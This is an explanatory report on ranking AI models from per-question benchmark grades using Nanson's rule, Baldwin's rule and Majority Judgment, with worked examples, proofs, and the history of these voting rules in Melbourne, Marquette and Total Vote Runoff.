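# Nanson's Rule, Baldwin's Rule and Majority Judgment as Ways to Rank Models from Graded Questions

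## Questions as voters and trial counts as grades

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Language models usually sample their answers randomly, so a model may solve a mathematics problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Many evaluators therefore run each model several times on every question and record the number of correct answers in a table, with one count for each model on each question. Most readers want a single list with the best model on top. A ranking rule is a procedure that turns the table into that list.

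Elections pose much the same problem, since many voters' views of the candidates have to be combined into one order. This report covers three voting rules for doing so. Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule, which go back to papers by E. J. Nanson (1882) and J. M. Baldwin (1926), score each candidate by how often it comes out ahead of its rivals, remove weak candidates, and score the rest again. Majority Judgment, the subject of a 2011 book by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, ranks candidates by their median grade.

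Applying any of these rules to a benchmark requires deciding what counts as a voter. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 reasoning models, treats each question as a voter. Precedents include Vote'n'Rank, a framework that applies eight voting procedures to multi-task benchmarks.

### The grade table

Suppose an evaluator runs N independent trials of each of L models on each of M questions and marks each trial right or wrong. A model's grade on a question is its number of correct trials, a whole number from 0 to N. The grade table has one row per model and one column per question. It omits the order of right and wrong answers, which loses no useful information if the trials are independent.

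The following small invented table, with three models, seven questions and N = 10, will serve throughout.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Correct trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 38 of 70 | 54.3% |
| B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 29 of 70 | 41.4% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27 of 70 | 38.6% |

The last column gives the accuracy order, which ranks the models by the share of all their trials that were correct. A is first, B second and C third. Every question gets the same number of trials, so pooling the 70 trials gives the same result as averaging the seven success rates.

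*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging of this kind as the prevailing way to rank models and collects the complaints against it. One complaint is that a few outlying tasks can dominate a mean, as happens in the table. A finishes nine correct trials ahead of B. A gains sixteen on Q2 and Q3 combined and one more on Q1, while B is ahead by two on each of the other four questions. Without Q2 and Q3, B would lead by 27 correct trials to 20.

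The accuracy order isn't obviously wrong here. A solved those two questions on 18 of 20 attempts and B on 2 of 20, which is a real difference in ability, and someone who cares about the expected number of correct answers should want it to count in full. But someone who wants to know which model does better on most questions will get the wrong answer from the accuracy order. Most of the disagreement between ranking rules comes from this difference in aims.

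### Two readings of the same table

The grades in each column rank the models. The order is A, B, C on Q1; A, C, B on Q2 and Q3; C, B, A on Q4; and B, A, C on the last three questions. Each question can then be treated as a voter whose ballot records the ranking but not the size of the gaps between grades. A's 9 against B's 8 on Q1 and A's 9 against B's 1 on Q2 both count only as A ranked above B. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules work from these rankings.

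The grades can instead be read along a row, as judgments on a common scale. C received a 6 four times and a 1 three times, and one can summarise that record without looking at A or B. Majority Judgment works this way. It treats each question as a voter who grades every candidate separately, and it takes a 6 from one question to mean the same as a 6 from another.

The two readings discard different information. If B's three 5s on Q5, Q6 and Q7 had been 10s, B's accuracy would rise to 62.9%, well above A's, but no question would rank the models differently, because B was already first on all three. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules would therefore return the same result. On the other hand, rankings don't require a common scale across questions. If the best model scores only 2 out of 10 on a hard question, that question still ranks the models, and its ranking counts as much as an easy question's.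 When a rule is applied along the rows, that 2 is compared with the 9s from easier questions and counts as a poor grade.

Majority Judgment summarizes a row by its median, the middle grade when the grades are sorted. The median of 1, 4, 6, 7, 10 is 6. Changing the 10 to a 7 lowers the mean from 5.6 to 5 but leaves the median at 6, because the median depends only on which grades lie above and below the middle, not on how far away they are. An even number of grades has two middle grades, and the lower median is the smaller of them, so the lower median of 1, 4, 6, 10 is 4.

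### Pairwise counts and the Condorcet winner

The simplest thing to do with a set of rankings is to compare the models two at a time. The pairwise count of X against Y, written P(X, Y), is the number of questions on which X has the higher grade, with a tie counting as half. Each question shares out exactly one point between the two models, so P(X, Y) + P(Y, X) = M. In the example:

- B beats A by 4 to 3 (B is ahead on Q4 to Q7).
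- B beats C by 4 to 3 (B is ahead on Q1 and Q5 to Q7).
- A beats C by 6 to 1 (C is ahead only on Q4).

A Condorcet winner is a model that, compared with each other model in turn, does better on more questions than it does worse. B narrowly qualifies because it does better than either rival on four out of seven questions, even though its accuracy is nearly 13 points below A's.

Pairwise comparison can rank models differently from accuracy only because it first combines the ten trials on each question into one vote. Suppose each trial voted instead, with A's first trial on each question matched against B's first, the second against the second, and so on, and a win counted whenever one model was right and the other wrong. A's wins minus its losses would then equal A's correct trials minus B's, 38 − 29 = 9, regardless of how the right and wrong answers lined up. The same holds for any pair of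 models, so a majority vote among trials would reproduce the accuracy order.

There may be no Condorcet winner, and a ranking rule still has to return a result when that happens. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM, a suite that tests language models on many tasks and records several metrics for each. The voters in this example are metrics, not questions. On the subject of formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model loses to one of the others by two metrics to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Searching over sets of three metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. We can infer little from that rate about how often questions would produce a cycle, since accuracy and speed conflict in a way that two mathematics problems need not.

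### Borda scores

Borda scores always give an order, though possibly one with ties. On each question, a model gets one point for every model it beats and half a point for every model it ties with, and its Borda score is the total over all questions. On Q1, A gets 2 points, B gets 1 and C gets 0. Hariri and colleagues define the same score by place. A model in place r out of L gets L − r points, and tied models each take the average of the places they occupy.

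Over the seven questions the scores come to 9 for A, 8 for B and 4 for C. There is a quicker way to get them. The points that X takes from one particular opponent Y, added up over all the questions, are by definition the pairwise count P(X, Y). Adding over the opponents gives

Borda score of X = the sum of P(X, Y) over every other model Y.

So A has 3 + 6 = 9, B has 4 + 4 = 8, and C has 1 + 3 = 4. The pairwise counts are enough to compute Borda scores without going back to the grades, even for a smaller group of models, as an elimination rule must do after each removal.

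The average follows at once. Let q be the number of models still under comparison. They form q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares out M points, one per question. The total is therefore Mq(q − 1)/2, and dividing by q gives an average Borda score of

M(q − 1)/2.

With seven questions and three models, the average Borda score is 7, so A and B are above average and C is below it. The average depends only on the number of questions and models, not on how well the models did. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) compares scores with the average using margins, where a model's margin against a rival is the number of questions it won minus the number it lost. A model's margins against all its rivals add up to twice its Borda score minus M(q − 1), which is positive exactly when the score is above average. The sums for A, B and C are +4, +2 and −6.

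Borda scoring is already common in AI evaluation, sometimes under another name. Gordienko and colleagues note that it gives the same ranking as the mean win rate, a widely used benchmarking rule. They also note that MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, has adopted Borda scoring. The mean win rate is the Borda score divided by the number of comparisons a model takes part in. Here each model faces two rivals on seven questions, or 14 comparisons, so A's Borda score of 9 gives a mean win rate of 9/14, or 64%.

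A comes first on both accuracy and Borda score, but B beats both A and C head to head. A has the higher Borda score because it beats C on six questions and B does so on only four, and those two extra points outweigh the single point by which B beats A. It is debatable whether results against C, the weakest of the three, should decide which of A and B is better. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules put B first, while Majority Judgment puts C first, even though C comes last on both accuracy and Borda score.

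### Borda, Condorcet and Nanson's problem

The conflict between Borda scores and head-to-head majorities dates from the 1780s. In *On elections by ballot* (published 1784), Borda objected to elections in which each voter names only one candidate. In his example of 21 electors, the candidate with the most first places (8) loses to each rival by 13 votes to 8. Borda proposed that voters rank all the candidates, with equal steps between the places, arguing that nothing in a ranking shows one step to be larger than another. He also proved that the resulting scores match the sums of the pairwise votes. Condorcet replied in a 1785 book, without naming him. *The French Connection* (Barnett 2020) reproduces Condorcet's counterexample, which has 81 voters and three candidates. The first candidate beats the second by 41 to 40 and the third by 60 to 21, but the second beats the third by 69 to 12 and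 wins the Borda count, 109 to 101. As with models A and B, the larger margin over the third candidate decides the result. Any points system that gives more for a first place than a second produces the same order between the two leaders, because each has 70 first and second places combined and the Borda winner has more firsts.

"Dispute" may be too strong a word. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784*, went through the records of the Paris Academy of Sciences and found rivalry over priority, but no evidence that the two men ever debated the matter. Borda's method always produces an order, but it can rank someone else above a candidate who beats every other candidate one on one. Condorcet's pairwise comparisons identify such a candidate when there is one, but they can also produce a cycle. Nanson's *Methods of Election*, read to the Royal Society of Victoria on 12 October 1882, reviews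 both methods and proposes another. His fundamental condition was that a method must not be able to produce a result "contrary to the wishes of the majority". Borda's count fails that condition, so Nanson kept the count but used it more than once.

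## Nanson's rule: removing every model below the average

Nanson's rule repeats the Borda count. Each round removes every model that scores at or below the average, then recalculates the scores using only the remaining models. A round with q models remaining works as follows.

1. Add up each model's pairwise counts against the other q − 1 models. The total is its Borda score for this round.
2. Work out the average score, M(q − 1)/2.
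3. Remove every model whose score is at or below the average.
4. If two or more models are left, start again at step 1 with only those models.

The last model left wins. If all the remaining models have the same score, the process stops and they tie.

On the table of models A, B and C the rule takes two rounds.

| Round | Models left | Borda scores | Average | Drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A 9, B 8, C 4 | 7 | C |
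| 2 | A, B | A 3, B 4 | 3.5 | A |

B wins, and the full order is B, A, C. A led the first round because of its results against C. Once C is removed, only the direct comparison between A and B is left, and B wins it.

First-round scores therefore don't determine the result. Goto and Nakada illustrate this with two elections of three voters each. In the first, two voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z and the third ranks them Y, Z, X. In the second, one voter ranks them X, Z, Y and two rank them Y, X, Z. X and Y get four points each and Z gets one in both elections, so Z is eliminated in both. But X then beats Y in the first election and loses to Y in the second.

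The half point for a tie also has a precedent in Nanson's 1882 paper. In the chapter *Cases of Bracketing*, Nanson allows voters to rank candidates as equals and shows that an exact count then needs half-votes. He also offers a simpler count in whole numbers, which reduces the influence of any voter who ranks candidates equal. The simpler count saved work for officials counting by hand, but an evaluator with a computer has no reason to use it.

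### Why a Condorcet winner always survives

Suppose X is a Condorcet winner. It is ahead of each rival on more questions than it is behind, so P(X, Y) is greater than M/2 for every rival Y. In a round with q models, X's Borda score is the sum of q − 1 of these counts. This sum is greater than (q − 1) × M/2, the average Borda score in that round, so X stays in. Removing other models doesn't change X's counts against the ones that remain, so the same argument applies in every later round until only X remains.

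This is essentially Nanson's proof, from the chapter *Cases of More than Three Candidates*. The size of the majorities doesn't matter: B beats each rival by the narrowest possible margin, 4 to 3, and its first-round score is still one point above the average.

Reversing the inequality shows that a model that loses to every other model is removed in the first round. Each of its pairwise counts is below M/2, so its score is below the average. For example, C loses 6 to 1 and 4 to 3, so it is removed in the first round.

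The same chapter proves something more general, which covers cases where no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose the models split into a strong group of l models and a weak group of m models, such that every strong model beats every weak one. The strong models could be locked in a cycle among themselves. Add up all their Borda scores:

- The l(l − 1)/2 pairs inside the strong group share M points each, which makes Ml(l − 1)/2.
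- The lm comparisons between a strong and a weak model give the strong side more than M/2 points each, which makes more than Mlm/2.

The total is greater than Ml(l + m − 1)/2, so the strong models' mean score is greater than M(l + m − 1)/2, the average for all the models. At least one strong model is therefore above the average and survives. The same argument applies in each later round, so the winner always comes from the strong group. A Condorcet winner is a strong group with only one member.

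These proofs depend on a Borda score being a sum of pairwise counts. Goto and Nakada credit a 1973 paper by Smith with showing that only Borda's way of awarding points by place gives an elimination rule this guarantee.

### Why the line is at the average

A threshold above the average would take fewer rounds, but it would sometimes remove a Condorcet winner. In the running example, the first-round scores were 9, 8 and 4, so a threshold of 8.5 would have removed B, which scored 8 and beats both its rivals.

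The threshold can't safely be raised even in selected cases, based on how the scores are spread, because different sets of rankings can produce the same scores. Suppose the ranking on another seven questions is A, B, C three times; B, A, C twice; C, A, B once; and C, B, A once. The Borda scores are again 9, 8 and 4, but now A beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. Anyone who has only the scores can't tell which of the two tables produced them, and so can't safely remove either A or B.

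Goto and Nakada prove that this is always so. Given any set of Borda scores and any candidate X who scores above the average, they construct pairwise margins under which X beats every rival and all the scores keep the same proportions. The construction divides X's surplus into a small winning margin against each rival, then adjusts the margins among the rivals until every total is correct. So if a rule that removes candidates based on their current Borda scores would remove X in one election, it would also remove X in an election where X is the Condorcet winner. Such a rule is safe if and only if it never removes a candidate who scores above the average. Nanson's rule removes everyone else, so it removes as many candidates per round as a safe rule of this kind can.

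The theorem covers only rules that decide each round from the Borda scores. An evaluator who has the whole table of pairwise counts can look for a Condorcet winner directly, and needs the elimination only when there isn't one or to rank the models below first place.

### "At or below" or "strictly below"

Nanson's rule excludes every candidate at or below the average, a threshold that many descriptions get slightly wrong. In the chapter *Method Proposed*, which deals with three candidates, Nanson rejects everyone who has "not more than the average number of votes polled". The formal version in *Statement of Method* excludes all who "have not polled above the average". Baldwin (1926) read the rule the same way in *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election*.

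Later writers often define the rule as removing only the candidates strictly below the average. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, define it as eliminating candidates "with less than the average Borda score". The documentation for *RuleNanson* in SVVAMP, a software package for studying voting rules, gives the same threshold. Niou (1987), in *A note on Nanson's rule*, had already complained that much of the literature misstated the rule, and showed that the misstated versions can change the outcome.

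An example with five questions and three models shows the difference. From best to worst, the models rank X, Y, Z on two questions, Y, Z, X on another two, and Z, X, Y on the fifth. The Borda scores are 5 for X, 6 for Y and 4 for Z, and the average is 5.

- Nanson's rule removes X and Z together, and Y wins.
- The strict version removes only Z. X then beats Y by 3 to 2, and X wins.

Here X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so whichever model wins, another model beats it. The two versions can disagree over first place only when there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner is always above the average, so both versions elect it.

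The two versions differ in a more principled way when models tie. Suppose two questions rank four models X, Y, Z, W from best to worst, a third ranks them Y, Z, X, W, and a fourth ranks them Z, Y, X, W. X beats W on all four questions and splits evenly with Y and with Z, so no model beats X head to head. Both versions remove W first. The scores are then 4 for X, 5 for Y and 3 for Z, with an average of 4. Nanson's rule removes X, which is at the average, and Z, which is below it, so Y wins alone even though it only ties with X head to head. The strict version removes only Z, and X and Y then tie for first place.

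Niou gave a counterexample showing that Nanson's original rule fails this weaker form of the Condorcet condition. Goto and Nakada prove that the strict version always puts a candidate in the top group if it beats at least one rival and loses to none. They also prove that both versions remove, in the first round, any candidate that loses to at least one rival and beats none. On that evidence, the strict version is better than Nanson's original.

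How often the choice matters depends partly on the number of questions, the number of remaining models and whether any grades tie. If no question has a tie, every Borda score is a whole number. When the number of questions is odd and the number of remaining models is even, the average ends in a half, so no model's score can equal it, as in the second round of the A, B, C example. With an even number of questions, or with ties in the grades, a model's score can equal the average in any round.

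If every score equals the average, both versions need a special instruction. Taken literally, Nanson's threshold would remove everyone, and the strict one would remove nobody, round after round. This happens in a perfectly balanced cycle, such as three questions that rank the models X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, which give each model three points. Goto and Nakada declare a tie among all remaining candidates. Nanson's paper left the matter to a casting vote. SVVAMP picks the candidate with the lowest index number, and its documentation wrongly states that equal scores mean every head-to-head comparison is a tie. In the balanced cycle, each model beats one rival by 2 to 1 and loses to the other by 2 to 1. For a benchmark, a tie is the sensible outcome, because an index number usually reflects only the order in which someone listed the models.

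### From a winner to a full ranking

Nanson wanted to fill a single post, so he only needed a winner. A benchmark has to rank all the models. Goto and Nakada do this by ranking models higher the longer they survive elimination. Models eliminated in the same round share a place.

Removing many models at once makes the tiers large. In *Cases of More than Three Candidates*, Nanson expected each round to remove about half the field, since in the long run as many candidates should fall below the average as above it, so eight candidates would need about three rounds. But a round can remove fewer than half. If two or three models lose almost everywhere, the others gain points from them, and well over half the field can be above the average.

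Nanson's rule can produce ties even when all the questions agree. Suppose every question in a benchmark ranks 20 models in the same order. The Borda scores are evenly spaced, so the first round removes the bottom ten models and the second removes the next five. The middle model of the remaining five scores exactly the average, so Nanson's rule removes it along with the two below it, and then separates the last two. The final ranking has tiers of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 10 models. The strict version produces slightly fewer ties, with tiers of 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 10. In both cases half the models tie for last place, although every question ranks them in the same order. These ties also affect how closely the ranking appears to agree with other rankings.

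Another problem is that the guarantee about Condorcet winners applies only to first place. Suppose four of seven questions rank four new models D, E, F, G, and the other three rank them F, G, D, E. Comparing each pair of models by majority gives the order D, E, F, G. The Borda scores are 15 for D, 8 for E, 13 for F and 6 for G, with an average of 10.5. E and G are below the average, so both drop out, and D then beats F. The final ranking puts D first, F second, and E and G last, although E beats F on four of the seven questions.

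Running the rule once for each place avoids this. The University of Melbourne filled multiple vacancies this way under a voting statute that Baldwin reproduces, removing each elected candidate and repeating the whole process with the rest. With D removed, the scores are 8 for E, 10 for F and 3 for G, against an average of 7. G drops out, then E beats F and takes second place. The final order is D, E, F, G. Whenever the pairwise majorities form a complete order, this procedure reproduces it, because each new run has a Condorcet winner. It also breaks up the large tiers at the bottom. The extra runs take almost no computing time, so for a leaderboard they seem preferable to ranking by round of removal.

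### Marquette and Melbourne

Edward Nanson was professor of mathematics at the University of Melbourne from 1875 to 1922. He campaigned for electoral reform and published a booklet on proportional representation, *Electoral Reform*, in 1899. He conceded in *Cases of More than Three Candidates* that, unless there were very few candidates, counting votes under his rule would be tedious in elections with a large electorate. He saw great practical advantages for such elections in Ware's method, which removes the candidate with the fewest first preferences and requires officials to count only one vote per ballot paper at a time.

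Marquette, Michigan, nevertheless used the rule in public elections. It was the only place known to do so, according to a 1926 book by Hoag and Hallett that Schulze quotes on a mailing list about election methods. Wakefield, also in Michigan, adopted the rule but never applied it, because of doubts about whether it was constitutional.

Gruber (2025) reports in *Nanson's voting method* that Marquette's city commission adopted Nanson's system in August 1918. Officials gave a candidate one point for each first choice, two for each second and three for each third, so lower totals were better. They then eliminated every candidate with more points than the average and counted again. Marquette seems to have used the strict version of the rule, since a candidate exactly on the average would have stayed in.

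Most of the city's elections in those years had only two candidates, so the count was needed only three times. In 1920 the unfamiliar ballot form confused voters, and officials threw out at least 100 papers. In 1928 Ralph Eldredge won a seat on the commission against Simon Anderson and William Janzen. Many people believed, without proof, that the Eldredge and Janzen camps had told their supporters to rank the other camp's candidate second, which would have given Anderson many third-choice points. Anderson won the next three-way race, in 1932, and announced that he would move at once to repeal the system. It was repealed in February 1933.

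Goto and Nakada, citing Gruber, attribute the repeal to the complexity of the count. Gruber's article gives at least as much weight to the suspicion of manipulation, and adds that voters found the system hard to understand and officials found it costly. It also reports that the winner of each of the three contests had the most first choices. Plurality voting on the same first choices would have elected the same people, so Marquette's elections include no case where the rule corrected a plurality result.

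The rule lasted much longer in universities. Narodytska and colleagues date its use at the University of Melbourne from 1926 to 1982 and at the University of Adelaide from 1968. They don't separate Nanson's rule from Baldwin's there, and Melbourne's 1926 statute differed from Nanson's proposal in that each round excluded only the candidate with the lowest score. Removing several candidates at once had saved Nanson's officials a good deal of counting, but Baldwin found that the extra rounds took only a few minutes with a table of pairwise counts.

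## Baldwin's rule: removing the lowest scorer each round

Baldwin's rule scores models the same way as Nanson's rule but removes only the one with the lowest Borda score each round. It then recalculates the scores among the remaining models and repeats until one is left.

The final ranking is the reverse of the order of removal. In the table of models A, B and C, the rule first removes C, which has 4 points, and then A, which loses to B by 4 to 3. The ranking is again B, A, C.

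Baldwin's rule also never removes a Condorcet winner. As shown in the proof for Nanson's rule, a Condorcet winner's score is above the average in every round, and the lowest score is never above the average.

### Where the two rules part

Without a Condorcet winner, the two rules can elect different models. Suppose eleven questions rank three new models D, E and F. Five questions rank them D, E, F; two rank them E, F, D; and four rank them F, D, E. The majorities form a cycle:

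- D beats E by 9 to 2.
- E beats F by 7 to 4.
- F beats D by 6 to 5.

The Borda scores are 14 for D, 9 for E and 10 for F, and the average is 11. Nanson's rule removes E and F together, so D wins. Baldwin's rule removes only E, and F then beats D by 6 to 5 and wins.

Electing D overrides F's 6 to 5 majority, and electing F overrides E's 7 to 4 majority. When one majority in a three-way cycle is narrower than the other two, Nanson's rule always overrides it. Suppose F's win over D is the narrowest. F gains less against D than it loses against E, so its score is below average and it drops out. D gains more against E than it loses against F, so its score is above average and it stays. D wins whether or not E survives the first round, because D beats E.

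Under Baldwin's rule, F wins because E, the only model that beats it, is removed in the first round. The margins are 7 for D over E, 3 for E over F and 1 for F over D. E scores lower than F when twice E's margin over F is less than the sum of the other two margins, and here 6 is less than 8. If twice E's margin had been more than that sum, F would have been removed first, and both Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule would have elected D.

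Nanson's rule thus counts D's heavy win over E as evidence that D is better than F. Baldwin's rule ignores E's results once E is out and compares D with F directly on all eleven questions, which appeals to anyone who doubts that results against a third model should decide between two others. Under Baldwin's rule, the winner always beats or ties the runner-up head to head, unless a tie for last place removes several models at once. Nanson's rule does not guarantee this, and here it ranks D above F even though F beats D head to head.

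But Baldwin's rule still depends partly on third-party results. E is last only because it lost so heavily to D, and if F had been removed first, D would have won. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, D also has a better claim to first place than F, because reversing D and F on one question would make D the Condorcet winner, whereas F would need to gain two questions against E to become one.

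### Ties for last place

Baldwin's rule needs an extra instruction when two or more models share the lowest score. Removing one of the five questions that rank the models D, E, F and one of the four that rank them F, D, E leaves nine questions. On those nine, D beats E by 7 to 2, E beats F by 6 to 3, and F beats D by 5 to 4. D has 11 points, and E and F tie for lowest with 8 each.

| Treatment of the tie | Result |
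|---|---|
| Remove E and F together | D first, E and F tied for second |
| Remove only E | F, D, E |
| Remove only F | D, E, F |
| Consider both orders | D and F can each win, E can't |

F can finish first or last depending on how the evaluator breaks one tie.

Goto and Nakada remove all the lowest scorers together and give them the same place. This never removes a Condorcet winner, and it treats tied models equally. But the ranking is less detailed than it would be if they removed one model at a time. In this example, E ties with F although E is ahead on six of the nine questions.

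Narodytska and colleagues instead use a fixed order to choose which tied candidate to remove, so every round removes exactly one. That order usually isn't based on the votes. If a leaderboard used alphabetical order, for example, renaming a model could change the winner.

An evaluator who wants to avoid both shared places and an arbitrary order can ask whether at least one sequence of tie-breaks would let a given model win. Researchers call this parallel-universes tie-breaking. Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, point out that this method doesn't depend on the candidates' names. The same question arises when the person running an election breaks the ties and wants a particular candidate to win.

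### The cost of checking every order

Mattei and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for Baldwin's rule. A proposed sequence of removals is quick to check, but every known method for finding a successful one, or showing that none exists, can require enormously more work as the election gets larger.

Their proof starts from a puzzle known to be NP-complete. Given a list of items and a collection of three-item sets, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the sets together contain every item exactly once. Mattei and colleagues turn each item and each set into a candidate, then add a candidate p, whom the person breaking ties wants to elect, and two others. The votes leave p tied for last place with all the set candidates. When the tie-break removes one of the set candidates, its three item candidates drop out over the next three rounds, and p is again tied with the remaining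 set candidates. Later, p ties with a stronger rival only if the removed sets contain every item exactly once. A quick way to decide whether p can win would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

The same question is easy to answer for the strict version of Nanson's rule. Each round removes everyone below the average score, so candidates with equal scores stay or go together. Mattei and colleagues note that the rule has to break a tie only at the end, among candidates who all have the highest score.

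Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters prove in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022; journal version 2026) that the problem remains NP-complete for Baldwin's rule even with exactly eight voters, or with any larger fixed even number. They contrast this with instant-runoff voting, which removes the candidate with the fewest first places. Eight voters can give first places to at most eight candidates, so instant-runoff voting can discard all the others immediately without affecting the result. Baldwin's rule can't do this because Borda scores depend on every place on the ballot.

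Having few candidates does help. Boehmer and colleagues give a method that works through sets of candidates instead of complete orders of removal. Adapted to Baldwin's rule, it marks a set as reachable if some sequence of tie-breaks removes exactly those candidates. It starts with the empty set. For each reachable set, it finds the remaining candidates with the lowest score and marks every set formed by adding any one of them as reachable. A candidate can win if the set of all the others is reachable.

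L candidates have 2^L possible subsets. For twenty models that is 1,048,576, which a computer can handle easily. A hundred models have too many subsets to list, but the method needs to visit only those that eliminations can reach, and without ties there is just one per round. The hardness result therefore matters in practice only for a long leaderboard with many ties for last place.

### A finer ranking for little extra work

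Baldwin's rule gives a much more detailed ranking than Nanson's rule because it removes one model at a time. When every question ranks 20 models in the same order, Baldwin's rule reproduces that order in full, while Nanson's rule puts ten of the models in a tie for last place.

Baldwin's rule can still misplace models below the top. In the previous section's example, four of seven questions rank four models D, E, F, G and the other three rank them F, G, D, E. Baldwin's rule removes G first, with 6 points. The remaining models then score 11 for D, 4 for E and 6 for F, so the rule removes E next, and D beats F by 4 to 3. The final order is D, F, E, G. This order separates E from G, which Nanson's rule left tied, but it still places F above E, although E is ahead of F on four questions. As with Nanson's rule, running the procedure again for each place would give the majority order D, E, F, G.

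Simulations by Boehmer and colleagues also suggest that Baldwin's rule is more reliable near the top of the ranking. At each of eleven noise levels, they generated 10,000 elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, in which each ballot was a noisy copy of one central ranking. They then compared several rules with the Kemeny ranking, the order that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Baldwin's rule, ranking by ordinary Borda score, and repeatedly picking out the highest Borda scorer were about equally close to it overall. Each disagreed with the Kemeny ranking on no pairs when there was no noise and on about a tenth of pairs when the ballots were completely random.

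Baldwin's rule agreed with the Kemeny ranking most often in the top positions, while repeatedly picking out the highest scorer agreed with it most often in the bottom positions. Boehmer and colleagues therefore suggest removing the lowest scorers to find the best candidates and picking out the highest scorers to avoid the worst. On a leaderboard, this is a reason to give less weight to the lower places that Baldwin's rule assigns, even when it leaves no ties.

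The extra rounds take very little computation. Both elimination rules need the table of pairwise counts, which takes one comparison per question for each pair of models, or 19,000 comparisons for 20 models and 100 questions. After a removal, each remaining model's new score is its old score minus its pairwise count against the removed model. In the eleven-question example, removing E takes D from 14 to 14 − 9 = 5 and F from 10 to 10 − 4 = 6. Completing Baldwin's rule for 20 models takes fewer than 200 such subtractions. Nanson's rule needs fewer rounds and somewhat fewer subtractions, but building the table takes most of the computation under either rule.

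### Baldwin's paper of 1926

Baldwin's paper, dated July 1926, was motivated by how much work it took to count votes by hand. In 1925, a joint conference of the University of Melbourne's Council, the Standing Committee of Convocation and the University Association considered how the university should hold elections. At its first meeting, it decided that the winner should need a majority. It judged Nanson's method the best of the majority methods but feared that counting the votes might take too much work unless there were few candidates.

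In his title, Baldwin calls his subject the technique of "the Nanson preferential majority system", so he presented the count as a way of carrying out Nanson's method. But the two methods can elect different candidates, as the example with D, E and F shows. Removing the lowest Borda scorer also predates Baldwin. According to Electowiki's *Baldwin's method*, Nanson noted in 1882 that the Dialectic Society of Trinity College, at the University of Melbourne, was already using it.

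### Total Vote Runoff

Almost a century later, Edward Foley, a professor of election law at Ohio State University, and the Harvard economist Eric Maskin proposed the same counting method for public elections. Foley developed the idea in correspondence with Maskin, and they presented it in the Washington Post in November 2022 as "Total Vote Runoff". Foley (2023) sets out the case at length in *Total Vote Runoff*. A candidate's "total votes" are its Borda score, a term Foley avoids because he thinks most Americans would find it off-putting.

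The proposal responded to Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, which used instant-runoff voting. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin. Among voters who expressed a preference between the two candidates in each pairing, Begich led Palin by 61.4% to 38.6% and Peltola by 52.5% to 47.5%, which made him the Condorcet winner.

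Foley's table of the ballots has enough detail to work out the other count. Unranked candidates share the points for the remaining places, so a ballot that ranks only one of the three gives half a point to each of the other two.

| Candidate | First places | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | 53,735 | 211,294 |
| Peltola | 75,733 | 186,850 |
| Palin | 58,920 | 167,020 |

Palin has the lowest total and goes out. Begich then beats Peltola by 87,669 to 79,360.

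Foley mainly argues that instant-runoff voting can eliminate a widely liked candidate because it considers only first places, whereas total votes use the whole ballot. He also expects the change to help moderate candidates who lose party primaries to more extreme rivals. The change is attractive in practice because voters would use the same ballots and only the test for elimination would change.

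He says that the procedure differs in operation from Baldwin's because, like instant-runoff voting, it stops as soon as one candidate has a majority of first places. Stopping early can't change the winner, because a candidate whom most voters put first beats everyone else head to head, so Baldwin's rule would elect that candidate anyway. But it leaves the remaining candidates unranked, so a leaderboard would need the full count.

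The objection that Foley discusses most is that supporters of an extreme candidate might vote strategically, ranking nobody else to avoid giving points to a moderate rival. He considers a race between a Trump-aligned Republican, a traditional Republican and a Democrat, in which the Democrat's supporters all rank the traditional Republican second. If the Trump-aligned candidate's supporters make up a share s of the voters and rank only their favourite, the traditional Republican's total exceeds that candidate's by at least 1 − 2.5s points per voter. This is positive whenever s is below 40%, so the traditional Republican can't be last. The tactic then fails, because either the Democrat goes out and the traditional Republican wins the final round, or the Trump-aligned candidate goes out.

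Ranking only one candidate can even backfire. In one of Foley's examples, 39% of voters rank only the Trump-aligned candidate, 21% rank the traditional Republican first and the Trump-aligned candidate second, and 40% rank the Democrat first and the traditional Republican second. The Trump-aligned candidate is eliminated, and the Democrat wins. If the 39% had ranked the traditional Republican second, that candidate would have won, and those voters would presumably have preferred that result.

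A different tactic succeeds with the same voters. If the 39% rank the Democrat second to push the traditional Republican into last place, then per 100 voters the Trump-aligned candidate has 99 total votes, the traditional Republican 82 and the Democrat 119. The traditional Republican is eliminated, and the Trump-aligned candidate beats the Democrat by 60 to 40. The example doesn't favour instant-runoff voting, though. Under that system the traditional Republican would be eliminated for having the fewest first places, and the Trump-aligned candidate would win without any strategic voting. Foley calls for more research, including simulations that compare the two systems.

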